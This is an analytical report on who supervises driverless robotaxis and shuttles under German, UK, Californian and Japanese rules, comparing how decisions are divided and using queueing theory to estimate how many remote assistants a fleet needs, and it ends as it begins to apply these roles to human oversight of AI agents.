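When the research services finished their report on 28 May 2026, no Level 4 system had reached the German market in significant numbers. Many cities had test projects in public transport, and some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis during the year. According to the studies and industry statements they reviewed, the biggest obstacle was the lack of internationally harmonised rules, because manufacturers can't sell enough vehicles in Germany alone. EU type approval for Level 4 vehicles was still limited to small series of up to 1,500. The supervisor's qualifications may add to the cost of a service, but on this evidence they are not the main reason for the slow start.

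The test projects offer limited evidence about the supervisor's job because they operate under different rules. During testing, the technical supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle constantly, and someone there must be able to override the system. The federal government expressly ruled out doing this remotely. Tests can therefore show how often a vehicle gets stuck and whether its proposals are sensible, but not how well a supervisor at a desk copes with several vehicles that they are not watching.

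### How Britain, California and Japan differ

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the responsibility on a company. Vehicles that travel with nobody on board able to take over need a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The Act itself does not require the operator's remote staff to have a particular degree. This makes it easier for an operator to organise the work sensibly, but an injured person or an inspector has to consult the company's procedures to find out who should have acted. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

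California also regulates mainly through the company and its safety case, although remote staff need a driver's licence. Unlike Germany, it requires continuous monitoring of each test car's status and communication link. It does not require every exception to a traffic rule to go through a named person.

Japan's rules come closest to Germany's. An amendment to its Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, requires a company with a permit for driverless operation to post a supervisor either in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring station. The remote supervisor must keep checking that the monitoring equipment works and end the operation if it doesn't. After a crash, they must alert the emergency services and send staff to the scene. The Japanese supervisor thus has a firmer duty to keep watch than the German one, but German law gives the supervisor a more detailed role in deciding how a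 stopped vehicle may continue.

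## How decisions are divided between vehicle, staff and rider

Passing an obstacle is one of several decisions on a driverless trip. Someone also has to choose where the car goes, decide when it stops and restarts, and get it off the road if it breaks down.

The table compares eight such decisions. To *propose* means to suggest a course of action, and to *approve* means to give the agreement the car needs before it may act. A party with a *veto* can block the action even after the others have agreed. The column on US remote assistance mainly reflects Waymo's practice. The column on remote driving covers only the time when a person is driving remotely.

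| Decision | US remote assistance | Remote driving | German technical supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the destination | Proposes: rider. Approves: fleet operator. Veto: fleet operator, which can end the trip early | Proposes: customer or fleet operator. Approves: fleet operator. Veto: remote driver, by stopping | Proposes: rider or keeper. Approves: keeper. Veto: vehicle, at the edge of its approved area |
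| Choose a path round an obstacle | Proposes: car or assistant. Approves: assistant, if the car is waiting for an answer. Veto: ADS | Remote driver decides alone | Proposes: vehicle. Approves: nobody if the vehicle can pass lawfully by itself, otherwise supervisor. Veto: vehicle |
| Depart from a traffic rule | Proposes: car or assistant. Approves: assistant, where the company requires it. Veto: ADS | Remote driver decides alone | Proposes: vehicle. Approves: supervisor. Veto: vehicle, if people would be in danger |
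| Stop now | Proposes: ADS, rider or, at some companies, staff. Approves: nobody. Veto: none described, but riders can cancel their own request | Remote driver decides alone; a lost link also stops the car | Proposes: vehicle, supervisor or any occupant. Approves: nobody. Veto: nobody |
| Resume after a stop | Proposes: ADS or assistant. Approves: assistant, if the car is waiting for an answer. Veto: ADS | Remote driver decides alone | Proposes: vehicle or supervisor. Approves: supervisor, after investigating the stop. Veto: vehicle |
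| Steer directly | Nobody at a desk | Proposes: remote driver. Approves: at Tesla, the ADS. Veto: at Tesla, software that caps the speed | Nobody at a desk; supervisor or helper, in the vehicle or beside it |
| Unlock the doors | Rider, with the handle; at Tesla, staff as well. Nobody need approve | Not part of the driving | No power for the supervisor in the Road Traffic Act |
| Remove the car | Proposes: staff or police. Approves: usually the fleet operator. Roadside crew, tow truck or police officer moves it | Remote driver moves it if it can still drive | Supervisor or helper drives it, or a truck takes it away; at once if it endangers traffic |

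Some entries on destinations and doors are inferences, because the German rules contain little about either and the companies have only partly described their practice.

### Breaking a rule and resolving a doubt

Regimes differ on who decides whether a vehicle may cross at a traffic light stuck on red. A remote driver who sees that the junction is clear can drive across, and is responsible for that decision like any other driver. A German Level 4 vehicle has to stop, propose the crossing and wait for the technical supervisor to approve it. In California, the company decides whether its car needs approval before crossing.

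When a traffic light has lost power, by contrast, traffic may lawfully cross under the ordinary priority rules, so a German vehicle that recognised the situation would not need a release. Some of Waymo's cars sent requests at dark signals during the San Francisco power cut, because Waymo's cars send them when uncertain. The German procedure therefore requires a person to approve every known breach of the rules, but not every doubtful judgement. A fleet could use both triggers, but this would produce more requests.

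The regimes also differ in whether a person and the vehicle must both clear a move. Under a release, the car moves only if the supervisor approves and the vehicle does not reject the move. A Waymo car moves only if its own automated driving system (ADS) clears the move, but it often proceeds before the assistant has answered.

Remote drivers don't need approval for each movement, but Tesla says its staff can take control only if the ADS grants access. Tesla did not say whether the ADS can still brake for something the remote driver has missed. Its cars have hit a fence and a barricade under remote control, which suggests that the ADS doesn't reliably do so.

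### Starting again after a stop

A Waymo car that has stopped behind a delivery van can set off by itself when the van leaves, while a German shuttle may have to wait for a person. Under an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, a vehicle without conventional driver's controls can leave a minimal risk condition only if the supervisor initiates it. The ordinance has no such rule for vehicles with a steering wheel and pedals, presumably because someone can get in and drive. But nobody may switch these vehicles' autonomous function back on while the equipment it needs is impaired.

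Suppose the van drives off ten seconds after the shuttle has declared a minimal risk condition. The shuttle stays where it is until the supervisor has looked into the stop, although it could have driven on at once if it had just waited behind the van. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to let their vehicles wait a little before they declare a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre. That would save the supervisor work, but passengers would wait longer for help if the van isn't going to move.

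### Steering and removing a stranded car

German law allows a person to steer a Level 4 vehicle from outside by walking alongside with a remote control, but only if the manual controls limit the vehicle to walking pace. The manufacturer must use technical means to limit the remote control's range to 6 metres in a straight line. For faster manual driving, the vehicle needs a driver's seat.

Someone 6 metres away can directly see the kerb or a child near the bumper. Tesla's staff in Austin and Palo Alto rely on cameras and a mobile network, but they can move a stuck car without anyone travelling to it. The German rule avoids relying on delayed video, but a shuttle may block a tram line until a helper arrives. A German fleet that wanted to move stuck cars remotely, as Tesla does, would presumably have to use the separate remote driving ordinance, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen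 Bundestages describe as allowing a remote person to take control of autonomous vehicles.

In 2024, Waymo told riders that if a car could not continue, its Roadside Assistance team would reach it within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. Waymo also said the team monitors all active cars, which seems to conflict with its 2026 statement that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. The two statements can both be true if the roadside team only looks out for cars that have stopped.

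### What riders can do

Under J3016, the rider in a robotaxi is a passenger and has no part in the driving. Riders nevertheless make several decisions that affect where the car goes and when it moves. Waymo's *In-car features* describes three buttons:

- "Start ride" sets the trip in motion, from the screen in the car or from the app.
- "Pull over" ends the ride early. The car looks for a safe place to stop, and the rider can still cancel the request.
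- "Support" connects the rider to Waymo's staff.

Riders can adjust the seats, windows, temperature and music, but they may not use any other controls, including the steering wheel. They can change the destination or add stops at any time in the app, according to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*.

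The in-car screen lists the option to pull over under cabin preferences, alongside temperature and legroom. This placement is reasonable for someone who wants to get out at the next corner but poor for a frightened rider who has never opened that menu.

Help is available around the clock. Waymo's *Contact Support* also advises riders to keep their phones handy so staff can call if other methods fail. After a rider pulls over mid-trip, staff may call into the car to check that everything is all right.

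The support representative who answers a rider may be unable to do much about the car. In a dispute covered by The Daily Dot, a Waymo representative told riders that staff had no way to "physically move the cars". One rider said they got out only after threatening to go live on social media. Waymo replied that riders can always pause the trip and leave by pulling the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. It added that these riders had pressed the button that made the car pull over, on a 30 mph road with a sidewalk.

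Both sides may be describing what they experienced. Someone who pulls the handle once and finds the door still shut could easily conclude that it is locked. If that is what happened, clearer instructions or a door that opens on the first pull would prevent much of the alarm.

At Tesla, the staff who talk to riders over the audio link can also send commands to the car. In Germany, the supervisor has to contact the passengers and can also approve a manoeuvre. Both arrangements let riders talk to someone who can act. Separating the jobs also has advantages, because an assistant who is calming a distressed rider may judge a traffic scene less carefully. Separate roles also make riders' privacy easier to protect. Zoox, for example, gives its tacticians no access to riders' personal information.

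### When staff overrule a rider

Waymo mentions only the rider as able to cancel a request to pull over. It has not said that staff can keep a car going after a rider has asked it to stop.

The rider chooses the destination, but the company can end the trip before reaching it. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short?* reports Sam Schwartz's account of a Waymo ride that ended early. Support staff suggested that he take another service, "probably Uber or Lyft". The company explained that its operations team had learned of planned protest activity. A human taxi driver might also refuse to go further, but the passenger could argue about where to get out.

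This case is evidence that Waymo can cut a trip short against the rider's wishes, but not that staff would send a rider somewhere else. Tesla's staff have commands to change the destination and to lock or unlock the doors. Tesla told the senator that some functions may be unavailable to staff, depending on the car's situation. It did not explain whether a rider has to agree to a new destination or can still open a door that staff have locked.

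Remote unlocking can let paramedics reach an unconscious rider, and remote locking can keep out someone who is trying to get in. Neither use requires staff to be able to keep a rider inside, so regulators could reasonably insist that the inside handle always works once the car has stopped.

### The emergency stop in German law

The German government's 2021 draft law gave only the technical supervisor the right to deactivate a vehicle. The Bundestag's transport committee extended this right to occupants, an idea from its discussions with consumer advocates. It described the change as an emergency stop that would make passengers feel safer. The committee also widened the definition of the minimal risk condition, which had covered the safety of other road users and third parties, to include the people on board.

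When an occupant uses the emergency stop, the vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition; the occupant does not apply the brakes directly. Germany's federal government expected the vehicle to halt at the next opportunity, not necessarily by braking hard. If a defect is the reason for stopping, the vehicle may cover the remaining distance only at walking pace.

A passenger can stop a shuttle without anyone's agreement, but only the supervisor can let it drive on.

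When passengers have the right to stop a shared vehicle, one of them can hold up everyone else, by mistake or as a prank, and the supervisor has to document the result of each investigation. Railways accept a similar risk with their emergency brakes. The right is most useful when the vehicle misreads the road and does not detect the error, because a passenger may see the danger when the supervisor, who does not have to watch constantly, does not.

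Passengers may also be given duties. The keeper must arrange for compliance with rules unrelated to steering, such as wearing seat belts, and can pass that responsibility on to the riders or the supervisor.

### Police and firefighters

Waymo designs its cars to recognise sirens and emergency lights and to pull over. In 2024, Waymo told riders that Support would then speak to the officers through the car's speakers. Officers who are not at the car can call the emergency line that California requires, and Waymo's US-based Event Response Team coordinates with officers after a crash. The company says it has trained more than 15,000 first responders, but they may still have to move a car themselves, as an officer did at the scene of a shooting.

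In Germany, the vehicle must recognise and follow police signals and instructions, and the supervisor must contact the emergency services where necessary. The ordinance's safety measures for manufacturers include a way for crews at a crash to shut down the autonomous functions safely and visibly, after which the vehicle responds only to manual controls. Crews must have up-to-date instructions for the shutdown. These provisions address crashes, so they may not help an officer who needs to clear an undamaged vehicle from a crime scene. Shutting the vehicle down makes it safe to work around but does not move it.

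### Many people can stop the car, but few can make it go

Under remote assistance and German supervision, it is much easier to stop a car than to set it moving. The vehicle can stop on its own, and a rider, police officer or German supervisor can stop it without anyone else's approval. Starting again usually depends on the vehicle's own decision, and often on a person's approval as well. This division makes sense because a driverless car is usually safer standing still. It also helps that the person decides only that the car should stop and the ADS chooses where, so a panicky rider is less likely to leave the car in a fast lane.

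Such broad power to stop can lead to unnecessary stops. Waymo says it provides more than 400,000 rides a week. If one ride in a thousand ended in an unnecessary request to pull over, there would be about 400 extra stops a week. Most would be harmless stops at the kerb, but some would hold up traffic.

Remote driving is an exception to the usual division of decisions, because the same person can both stop the car and make it go. Tesla's nudges and Waymo's 2 mph shoulder tool are partial exceptions. They give staff only limited power, because few people are allowed to use them and the car moves slowly. But one person's decision may still be enough to move the car, and there is then no second judgement to catch a mistake unless the ADS keeps checking the path.

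Police instructions are another exception. In Germany, they take precedence over traffic lights, so a vehicle can follow an officer's signal through a red light without a release. This is sensible at a busy junction if the vehicle can distinguish police officers from other people in bright jackets.

The school bus case is more troubling because an assistant's answer to an ordinary request was enough to set the car moving, without any special tool. Waymo can send such a request to any available assistant certified to handle it, so more assistants may be able to set a car moving than it appears.

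Restricting the power to move the car can also leave riders exposed to harassment. Anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, and harassers have done this to riders. A rider can call 911 through the app, which also alerts Support, and the car may address bystanders through an external speaker. But Waymo has told riders that the car may stay stopped until the police arrive. Changing the destination does not help if somebody is blocking the way.

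If someone blocked the car and threatened the rider, a human driver might reverse or edge round the person. Letting riders or remote staff force the car forward would be dangerous because they could drive it into someone, and remote staff would see a delayed picture. It would be safer to let the rider or an assistant report the threat, so that the car leaves by any clear path while one is still open. The ADS could still refuse to move, and the rider would still need the police if there were no clear path.

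## How many vehicles one person can cover

A car that needs a person's answer may have to stand still until someone is free, so staffing affects riders as much as the rules about who decides do. Waymo disclosed in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time. Its 3,000 vehicles drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

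### What Waymo's figures show

With 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants on duty, there are about 43 vehicles per assistant, counting the whole fleet. Futurism put the figure at about 41. But a car creates work for an assistant only when it is in service, so miles and rides are a better guide to workload. Averaged over the 168 hours in a week, the fleet drove about 23,800 miles and provided about 2,400 rides an hour, or about 340 miles and 34 rides for each assistant on duty.

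These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's staff do not drive the cars. At 34 rides an hour, an assistant working without pausing could spend at most 106 seconds on each ride. The fleet drove about ten miles per ride, including empty trips between riders, and no car can cover ten miles of city streets in that time. The AV Market Strategist, a newsletter that Human Progress quotes, draws the same conclusion from the 70 assistants and 3,000 vehicles.

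The figures do not show how often the cars ask for help. The table shows what three workloads would mean if an assistant takes 30 seconds on average to answer a request.

| Share of time assistants are busy | Answers per assistant-hour | Miles driven per answer | Answers per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 28 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 60 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 108 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Every row is consistent with 70 assistants and 3,000 cars, so a typical ride might involve no human answers or several. There could be more requests than answers, because Waymo's cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. If they resolved four out of five, one answer every 28 miles would mean one request every 5.7 miles.

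Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks how often requests come in by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but it treats the numbers as confidential. It also withheld its "operator-to-vehicle ratios", although the same letter gives the figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 vehicles. The confidential ratios are presumably more detailed, such as the number of cars on the road per qualified assistant in the busiest hour, and a regulator would learn more from them.

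### Parked cars, specialists and shifts

Some of the 3,000 cars are always charging, being cleaned or waiting for riders. Waymo does not publish how many are in service (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). On a Wednesday afternoon in October, about 200 Waymo cars, counted from video, stood in one San Francisco depot (Herger, *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, 2026).

If the moving cars average 15 miles per hour, including stops at lights, it takes roughly 1,590 of them to drive 23,800 miles in an hour. That is about 23 moving cars per assistant, around half the ratio for the whole fleet. It would be 34 at 10 miles per hour and 17 at 20. These are averages over the week, so the number of moving cars per assistant is probably higher in the evening rush unless Waymo adds staff then.

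The 70 people also do different jobs, and some belong to the event response team. If ten were on that team, the other 60 would each cover 50 vehicles. An assistant certified only to check whether a rider has left the car cannot help with a blocked lane, so fewer than 70 people may be available for the hardest requests.

A company must also employ more assistants than it has on duty. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Keeping seventy people on duty therefore requires a staff of roughly 300, before holidays and sick leave. By that count, Waymo would have about ten vehicles per assistant employed, compared with 43 per assistant on duty at a given moment. The lower ratio is closer to what determines the wage bill.

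### Figures from other fleets

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, is a useful comparison because it disclosed both its staffing and how often its cars needed help. In November 2023, shortly after Cruise had taken its driverless cars off the road, The New York Times reported that Cruise had employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise told CNBC that its cars started a remote assistance session every 4 to 5 miles and received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

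Cruise's numbers are consistent with each other. An assistant who covers 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy 30% of the time, and one who covers 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time is busy 80% of the time. The reported 1.5 workers per vehicle is also consistent with 15 to 20 vehicles per assistant, because the total workforce would include people who clean, charge, repair and retrieve cars.

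The same confusion surrounds Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company. According to the newsletter in Human Progress, it had reached one remote operator for every 20 vehicles by its earnings call for the first quarter of 2025 and was aiming for one for every 30 by the end of that year. In Pony.ai's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou said that remote assistance had become more efficient but gave no ratio, so the call does not show whether the company met its target.

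A few months later, Lou said that Pony.ai needs only three operations staff for every 100 robotaxis, according to *2026 年第二季度财报会议实录* (2026), the Chinese transcript of the second-quarter 2026 earnings call. An analyst had asked about remote assistance, vehicle use, charging and maintenance, but Lou's answer was mostly about depots, where the cars find a free charger and park by themselves. He compared the three staff with the 100 drivers that 100 ordinary taxis need for cleaning, charging and upkeep.

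Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an analysis of whether Pony.ai's growth can last, says public information does not show whether the three people per 100 vehicles include remote assistants, engineers or head-office staff. It also reports that Pony.ai had 481 operations employees at the end of 2025 and just over 1,400 robotaxis by late March 2026. That is about 34 operations employees per 100 vehicles, or eight on duty at a time if they cover every hour of the week. Although some of them work on the company's driverless trucks and the fleet has since grown to 2,768 robotaxis, three per 100 is so much lower that it probably describes only part of the work.

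Regulators in some countries have set ratios themselves. In trial guidelines from December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport required at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. According to the newsletter, that requirement has since loosened. In Eiheiji, Japan, a service began in March 2021 with one remote person for three slow carts on a former railway route. German law sets no maximum number of vehicles per technical supervisor.

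| Fleet or rule | Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | 1 per 43 | Staff on duty, including the event response team; whole fleet | Calculated from Waymo |
| Cruise | November 2023 | 1 per 15 to 20 | Remote assistants; driverless cars | Company statement to CNBC |
| Cruise | November 2023 | 1.5 per vehicle | All operations workers | The New York Times |
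| Pony.ai | Early 2025 | 1 per 20 | Remote operators; whether parked cars count is unclear | Newsletter in Human Progress |
| Pony.ai | Second quarter of 2026 | 3 per 100 | "Operations staff"; unclear whether this includes remote assistants | *2026 年第二季度财报会议实录* |
| Chinese rule | December 2023 | At least 1 per 3 | Remote safety officers; fully driverless taxis | Ministry of Transport |
| Eiheiji, Japan | March 2021 | 1 per 3 | Remote person; slow carts on a fixed route | Service design |

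The newsletter concludes from Waymo's 43 vehicles per assistant and Pony.ai's 20 that Waymo is far ahead. That may be right if Pony.ai counted its whole fleet. If it counted only cars on the road, its figure should be compared with Waymo's 23 or so moving cars per assistant, and the gap almost disappears. Neither company has disclosed enough to show which comparison is right.

The one-to-three ratios in China and Japan are also for a different job. A remote safety officer constantly watches three cars in case something goes wrong, whereas a Waymo assistant waits for requests. One person can watch only a few vehicles at once, but how many an assistant can cover depends on how often requests come and how long they take.

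### Requests per minute times minutes per request

The average number of busy assistants equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. If ten requests arrive every minute and each takes half a minute, five assistants are busy on average. Queueing theorists call this number the *offered load*.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars on the road, each car asks for help every 30 minutes and an assistant needs 30 seconds to answer. The fleet sends 1,000 ÷ 30 = 33.3 requests a minute, so on average 33.3 × 0.5 = 16.7 assistants are busy. Cruise's figures suggest that these assumptions are plausible. At 10 miles per hour, a car that asks every four to five miles does so every 24 to 30 minutes, and if it gets help for 2% to 4% of the time, each session lasts roughly 30 to 70 seconds.

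This calculation also gives the minimum number of assistants, which is 17. That many could just keep up over a long period. With 16, requests would arrive faster than the staff could answer them, and the queue would keep growing.

The workload halves if the cars request help half as often or if each answer takes half as long. A company can therefore cover more cars per person by improving its driving software, raising the threshold at which cars request help, or designing a screen that lets assistants answer faster. A higher threshold or hurried answers can make the service less safe, so a rise in cars per person is good news only if it comes from better software.

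### How long a car waits

Requests arrive unevenly. Several may come in the same second, and then none for a while, so some cars have to wait even when there are enough assistants on average.

In 1917 the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published formulas for telephone exchanges that still help call centres decide how many people to hire. The one for callers who wait in a queue is now known as *Erlang C*. It needs only the load, *a*, and the number of staff, *c*. The chance that a request has to wait is

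P(wait) = X ÷ (S + X)

where X = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ ÷ k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1. X represents the situations in which all the assistants are busy, and S represents those in which at least one is free. The average wait over all requests, including those that somebody answers at once, is

mean wait = P(wait) × answer time ÷ (c − a)

The last part of the formula, c − a, is the number of spare staff. As it approaches zero, the wait becomes extremely long. The table applies the formula to the fleet of 1,000 cars.

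| Assistants on duty | Cars per assistant | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 59 | 98% | 91% | 82 seconds |
| 18 | 56 | 93% | 67% | 15 seconds |
| 20 | 50 | 83% | 34% | 3 seconds |
| 24 | 42 | 69% | 6% | 0.3 seconds |

With 20 assistants, two-thirds of requests get an immediate answer, and about 1% wait more than half a minute. With 17, the average wait is 27 times as long, although each assistant covers only 59 cars instead of 50. If a company reported only its number of cars per assistant, readers would learn almost nothing about how long its cars stand in the road.

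Pooling greatly shortens waits. The 20 assistants in the example share one queue. If each instead looked after a fixed group of 50 cars, the ratio and the workload would be the same, but the average wait would be well over a minute, because one assistant might have four cars waiting while a colleague had none. This is a good reason for Waymo and Tesla to send each request to whoever is free, although an assistant who always covers the same streets would know them better.

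Certifying assistants for only some types of request reduces this benefit. If half the requests need one qualification and half need another, and ten of the 20 assistants hold each qualification, the average wait rises from 3 seconds to about 9. Assistants who hold both qualifications avoid the problem but need more training.

Erlang C assumes that cars send requests independently and that answer times vary in a particular way, with many short answers and a few long ones. If nine requests in ten took 10 seconds and the tenth took three and a half minutes, the average would still be 30 seconds, but the mean wait would rise to roughly 8 seconds, because a few difficult cases would tie up several assistants at once. The independence assumption is the bigger weakness. It is reasonable on an ordinary day, when the delivery van holding up one car has nothing to do with the road works holding up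 another, but it fails when one event affects hundreds of cars.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

Suppose heavy rain or a large street festival doubles the number of requests in the invented fleet, to 66.7 a minute. Twenty assistants can answer 40 a minute, so the queue grows by 26.7 cars every minute and reaches about 267 after ten minutes. A car that joins the queue then will wait almost seven minutes, compared with an average of three seconds before the increase.

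This calculation slightly exaggerates the problem because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. A car that is already waiting does not send a new request, so in a fleet of exactly 1,000 cars the queue would reach about 195 after ten minutes. It would eventually level off at around 400, when the other 600 cars would send only as many requests as the staff could answer.

Recovery is slow as well. If 267 cars are waiting when the rain stops and requests return to 33.3 a minute, the staff can answer only 6.7 more requests a minute than arrive, so they need 40 minutes to clear a queue that built up in ten. The company would have needed at least 34 assistants on duty instead of 20 to avoid the queue.

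Such a surge occurred during the San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's requests about dark traffic signals piled up. The number of signals the cars crossed does not explain the backlog by itself. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a request that took 30 seconds to answer, and the crossings had been spread evenly over six hours, there would have been about 19 requests a minute, enough to keep ten people busy. Waymo probably had several times that number on duty, though it has published no figure for that day and its staff also had other cities to serve. But if half the crossings had fallen within one hour, answering the requests would have taken 29 people on top of the ordinary work.

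Other effects could have made the queue longer than that. A dark junction full of cars takes longer to assess than a single obstacle, so answers may have taken more than 30 seconds. A robotaxi waiting for an answer also blocks the lane, and the next robotaxi behind it may then send a request for a way around. These extra requests can make the queue grow much faster than the simple calculation predicts. Waymo's account broadly fits the model, but nobody outside the company can work out which effect mattered most without knowing the number of requests and staff.

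Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It said that it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and that it would now give all its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This is sensible, because one fact about an outage can replace thousands of separate answers. However, an error in that information would affect every car that relies on it, while an assistant's wrong answer affects only one.

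A company can also reduce the number of cars on the road, as Zoox does when its staff are too busy. This works well at the beginning of a surge, before cars get stuck. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during the power cut, but a car already waiting at a dark junction has to clear the junction before it can return to its depot.

A fault in the fleet itself is worse because it mainly creates one large batch of requests, rather than raising the rate at which they arrive. On the evening of 31 March 2026, around a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, and the police attributed the stoppage to a system failure. The time to clear a batch is the number of cars multiplied by the time each one needs, divided by the number of staff. If each of 100 cars needed 30 seconds from one of 20 assistants, the last car would be moving again after two and a half minutes.

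Remote advice can't help a car whose driving software has failed, so someone has to go to the car and drive or tow it away. If that took 30 minutes per car, including the journey through the traffic that the stopped cars had caused, ten roadside crews would need five hours to clear 100 cars, however many remote assistants the fleet had. A fleet with few vehicles per assistant could therefore still have far too few people when many cars fail at once, and a regulator assessing how it would cope should also ask about roadside crews.

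### Fan-out, a measure from robotics

Researchers who study people controlling groups of robots faced this problem long before robotaxi companies did. They call the number of robots one person can handle at once *fan-out*, a term Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich defined in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003).

Fan-out depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level. In its simplest form,

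fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a car drives for 29.5 minutes without help and then needs 30 seconds of a person's time, its fan-out is 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60. The offered load gives the same limit, since 1,000 cars divided by 16.7 busy assistants is also 60. In the queueing example, 50 cars per assistant was comfortable and 59 was not, so fan-out is an upper limit, not a target. The formula assumes that cars need help one at a time and that the person is always working.

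Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into finding the robot that needs attention, switching to its situation, solving the problem, and expressing the solution as a command. Software that assigns requests, as Waymo's and Tesla's does, removes the first step but cannot remove the second. It may make switching slower, because an assistant's next request can come from a car in a different city. Letting the assistant approve the car's own plan saves time on the command.

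Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), extended the formula to include the time vehicles spend waiting. Some vehicles wait in a queue, and others wait because the person has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise they need help. Robotaxis that send a request avoid most of the second kind of waiting. But a car that misreads the road without sending a request is in much the same position as a drone whose controller doesn't realise it needs help.

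### How busy people can safely be

Neither queueing theory nor fan-out accounts for people performing worse when they are overloaded. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, reports a simulator experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

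Redirecting a missile resembles remote assistance in that the missiles flew themselves and the person made occasional decisions about where they should go. But each participant was responsible for the same group throughout and had to keep track of all of them, whereas an assistant sees one car at a time and then forgets it. The limit of 12 to 16 vehicles therefore should not be applied to robotaxis. The 70% threshold may carry over better, since it concerns a person's workload and not the number of vehicles, but it needs to be tested on remote assistants before anyone treats it as established for them.

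If it did apply, the fleet of 1,000 cars would need 24 assistants instead of 20. The mean wait would fall from 3 seconds to 0.3, which hardly matters to a rider. The four extra assistants would mainly reduce mistakes, so a company that planned its staffing by waiting time alone would see no reason to hire them.

Remote staff can also have too little to do. Under the Chinese rule of one person for three cars, the same fleet would need 334 people. If they only answered requests, each would be busy 5% of the time. The rule makes more sense if they watch the cars, but people are poor at sustained watching. A fixed ratio is quick for an inspector to check and leaves plenty of staff for a surge in requests, but it requires the same staffing whether a car requests help every five minutes or once a day.

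A limit on waiting times would suit request-based assistance better. A regulator could require, for instance, that 99% of the requests that keep a car stopped get an answer within 30 seconds, and that the company shows what happens when requests double. It would also have to check the answers' accuracy, since the easiest way to shorten the queue is to hurry the staff.

### What happens as fleets grow

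Waymo had about 4,000 cars and more than half a million paid rides a week by October 2026, and it reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Stumpf gives no new staffing figure. At February's ratio of cars to assistants, Waymo would need about 93 assistants on duty for 4,000 cars, 186 for 8,000 and 465 for 20,000. If it still had 70 on duty, each would now cover 57 cars and 43 rides an hour.

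Waymo expects to need fewer remote assistants than the ratio implies, because its cars send fewer requests per mile than they used to. If requests per mile halved while the fleet grew fivefold, the workload would grow only two and a half times. Expanding to new cities could raise the request rate, because the software will encounter unfamiliar streets and customs there.

A larger fleet also needs fewer assistants per car, even with the same cars, because a larger pool of assistants evens out random peaks in requests. At the invented fleet's request rate, four separate fleets of 1,000 cars would need 80 assistants in total for a mean wait of 3 seconds. A single fleet of 4,000 could have a slightly shorter wait with 72, raising the ratio from 50 to about 56 cars per assistant.

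The saving would leave the 72 assistants busy 93% of the time instead of 83%, far above the 70% that Cummings and Guerlain suggest. A lasting 8% increase in requests would be enough to overwhelm them, compared with 20% for the smaller fleet's staff. If the company kept its assistants busy no more than 70% of the time, it would need 24 for 1,000 cars and 96 for 4,000. Both work out at about 42 cars per assistant, so a larger fleet would have no advantage, and only fewer or shorter requests could improve the ratio.

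As a fleet grows, a shared failure also leaves more cars needing help at once. If a power cut or software fault stops 5% of the cars, that is 150 cars in a fleet of 3,000 and 1,000 in a fleet of 20,000. At 30 seconds per request, 70 assistants would need about seven minutes to answer all 1,000, and 465 would need just over one. A company that uses better software to keep its staff small would therefore spend less on ordinary days but have longer queues in an emergency, unless its cars could cope by themselves.

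## The same roles for people who oversee AI agents

Companies that run AI agents, like robotaxi companies, have to decide how many people should oversee the software and what those people may do. An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. A coding agent, for instance, reads a company's program files, changes them, runs tests and submits the result. The *agent operator* is the organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for its use. Its *oversight staff* are the people it assigns to approve, advise, stop or review its agents.

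### Answering, taking over and releasing

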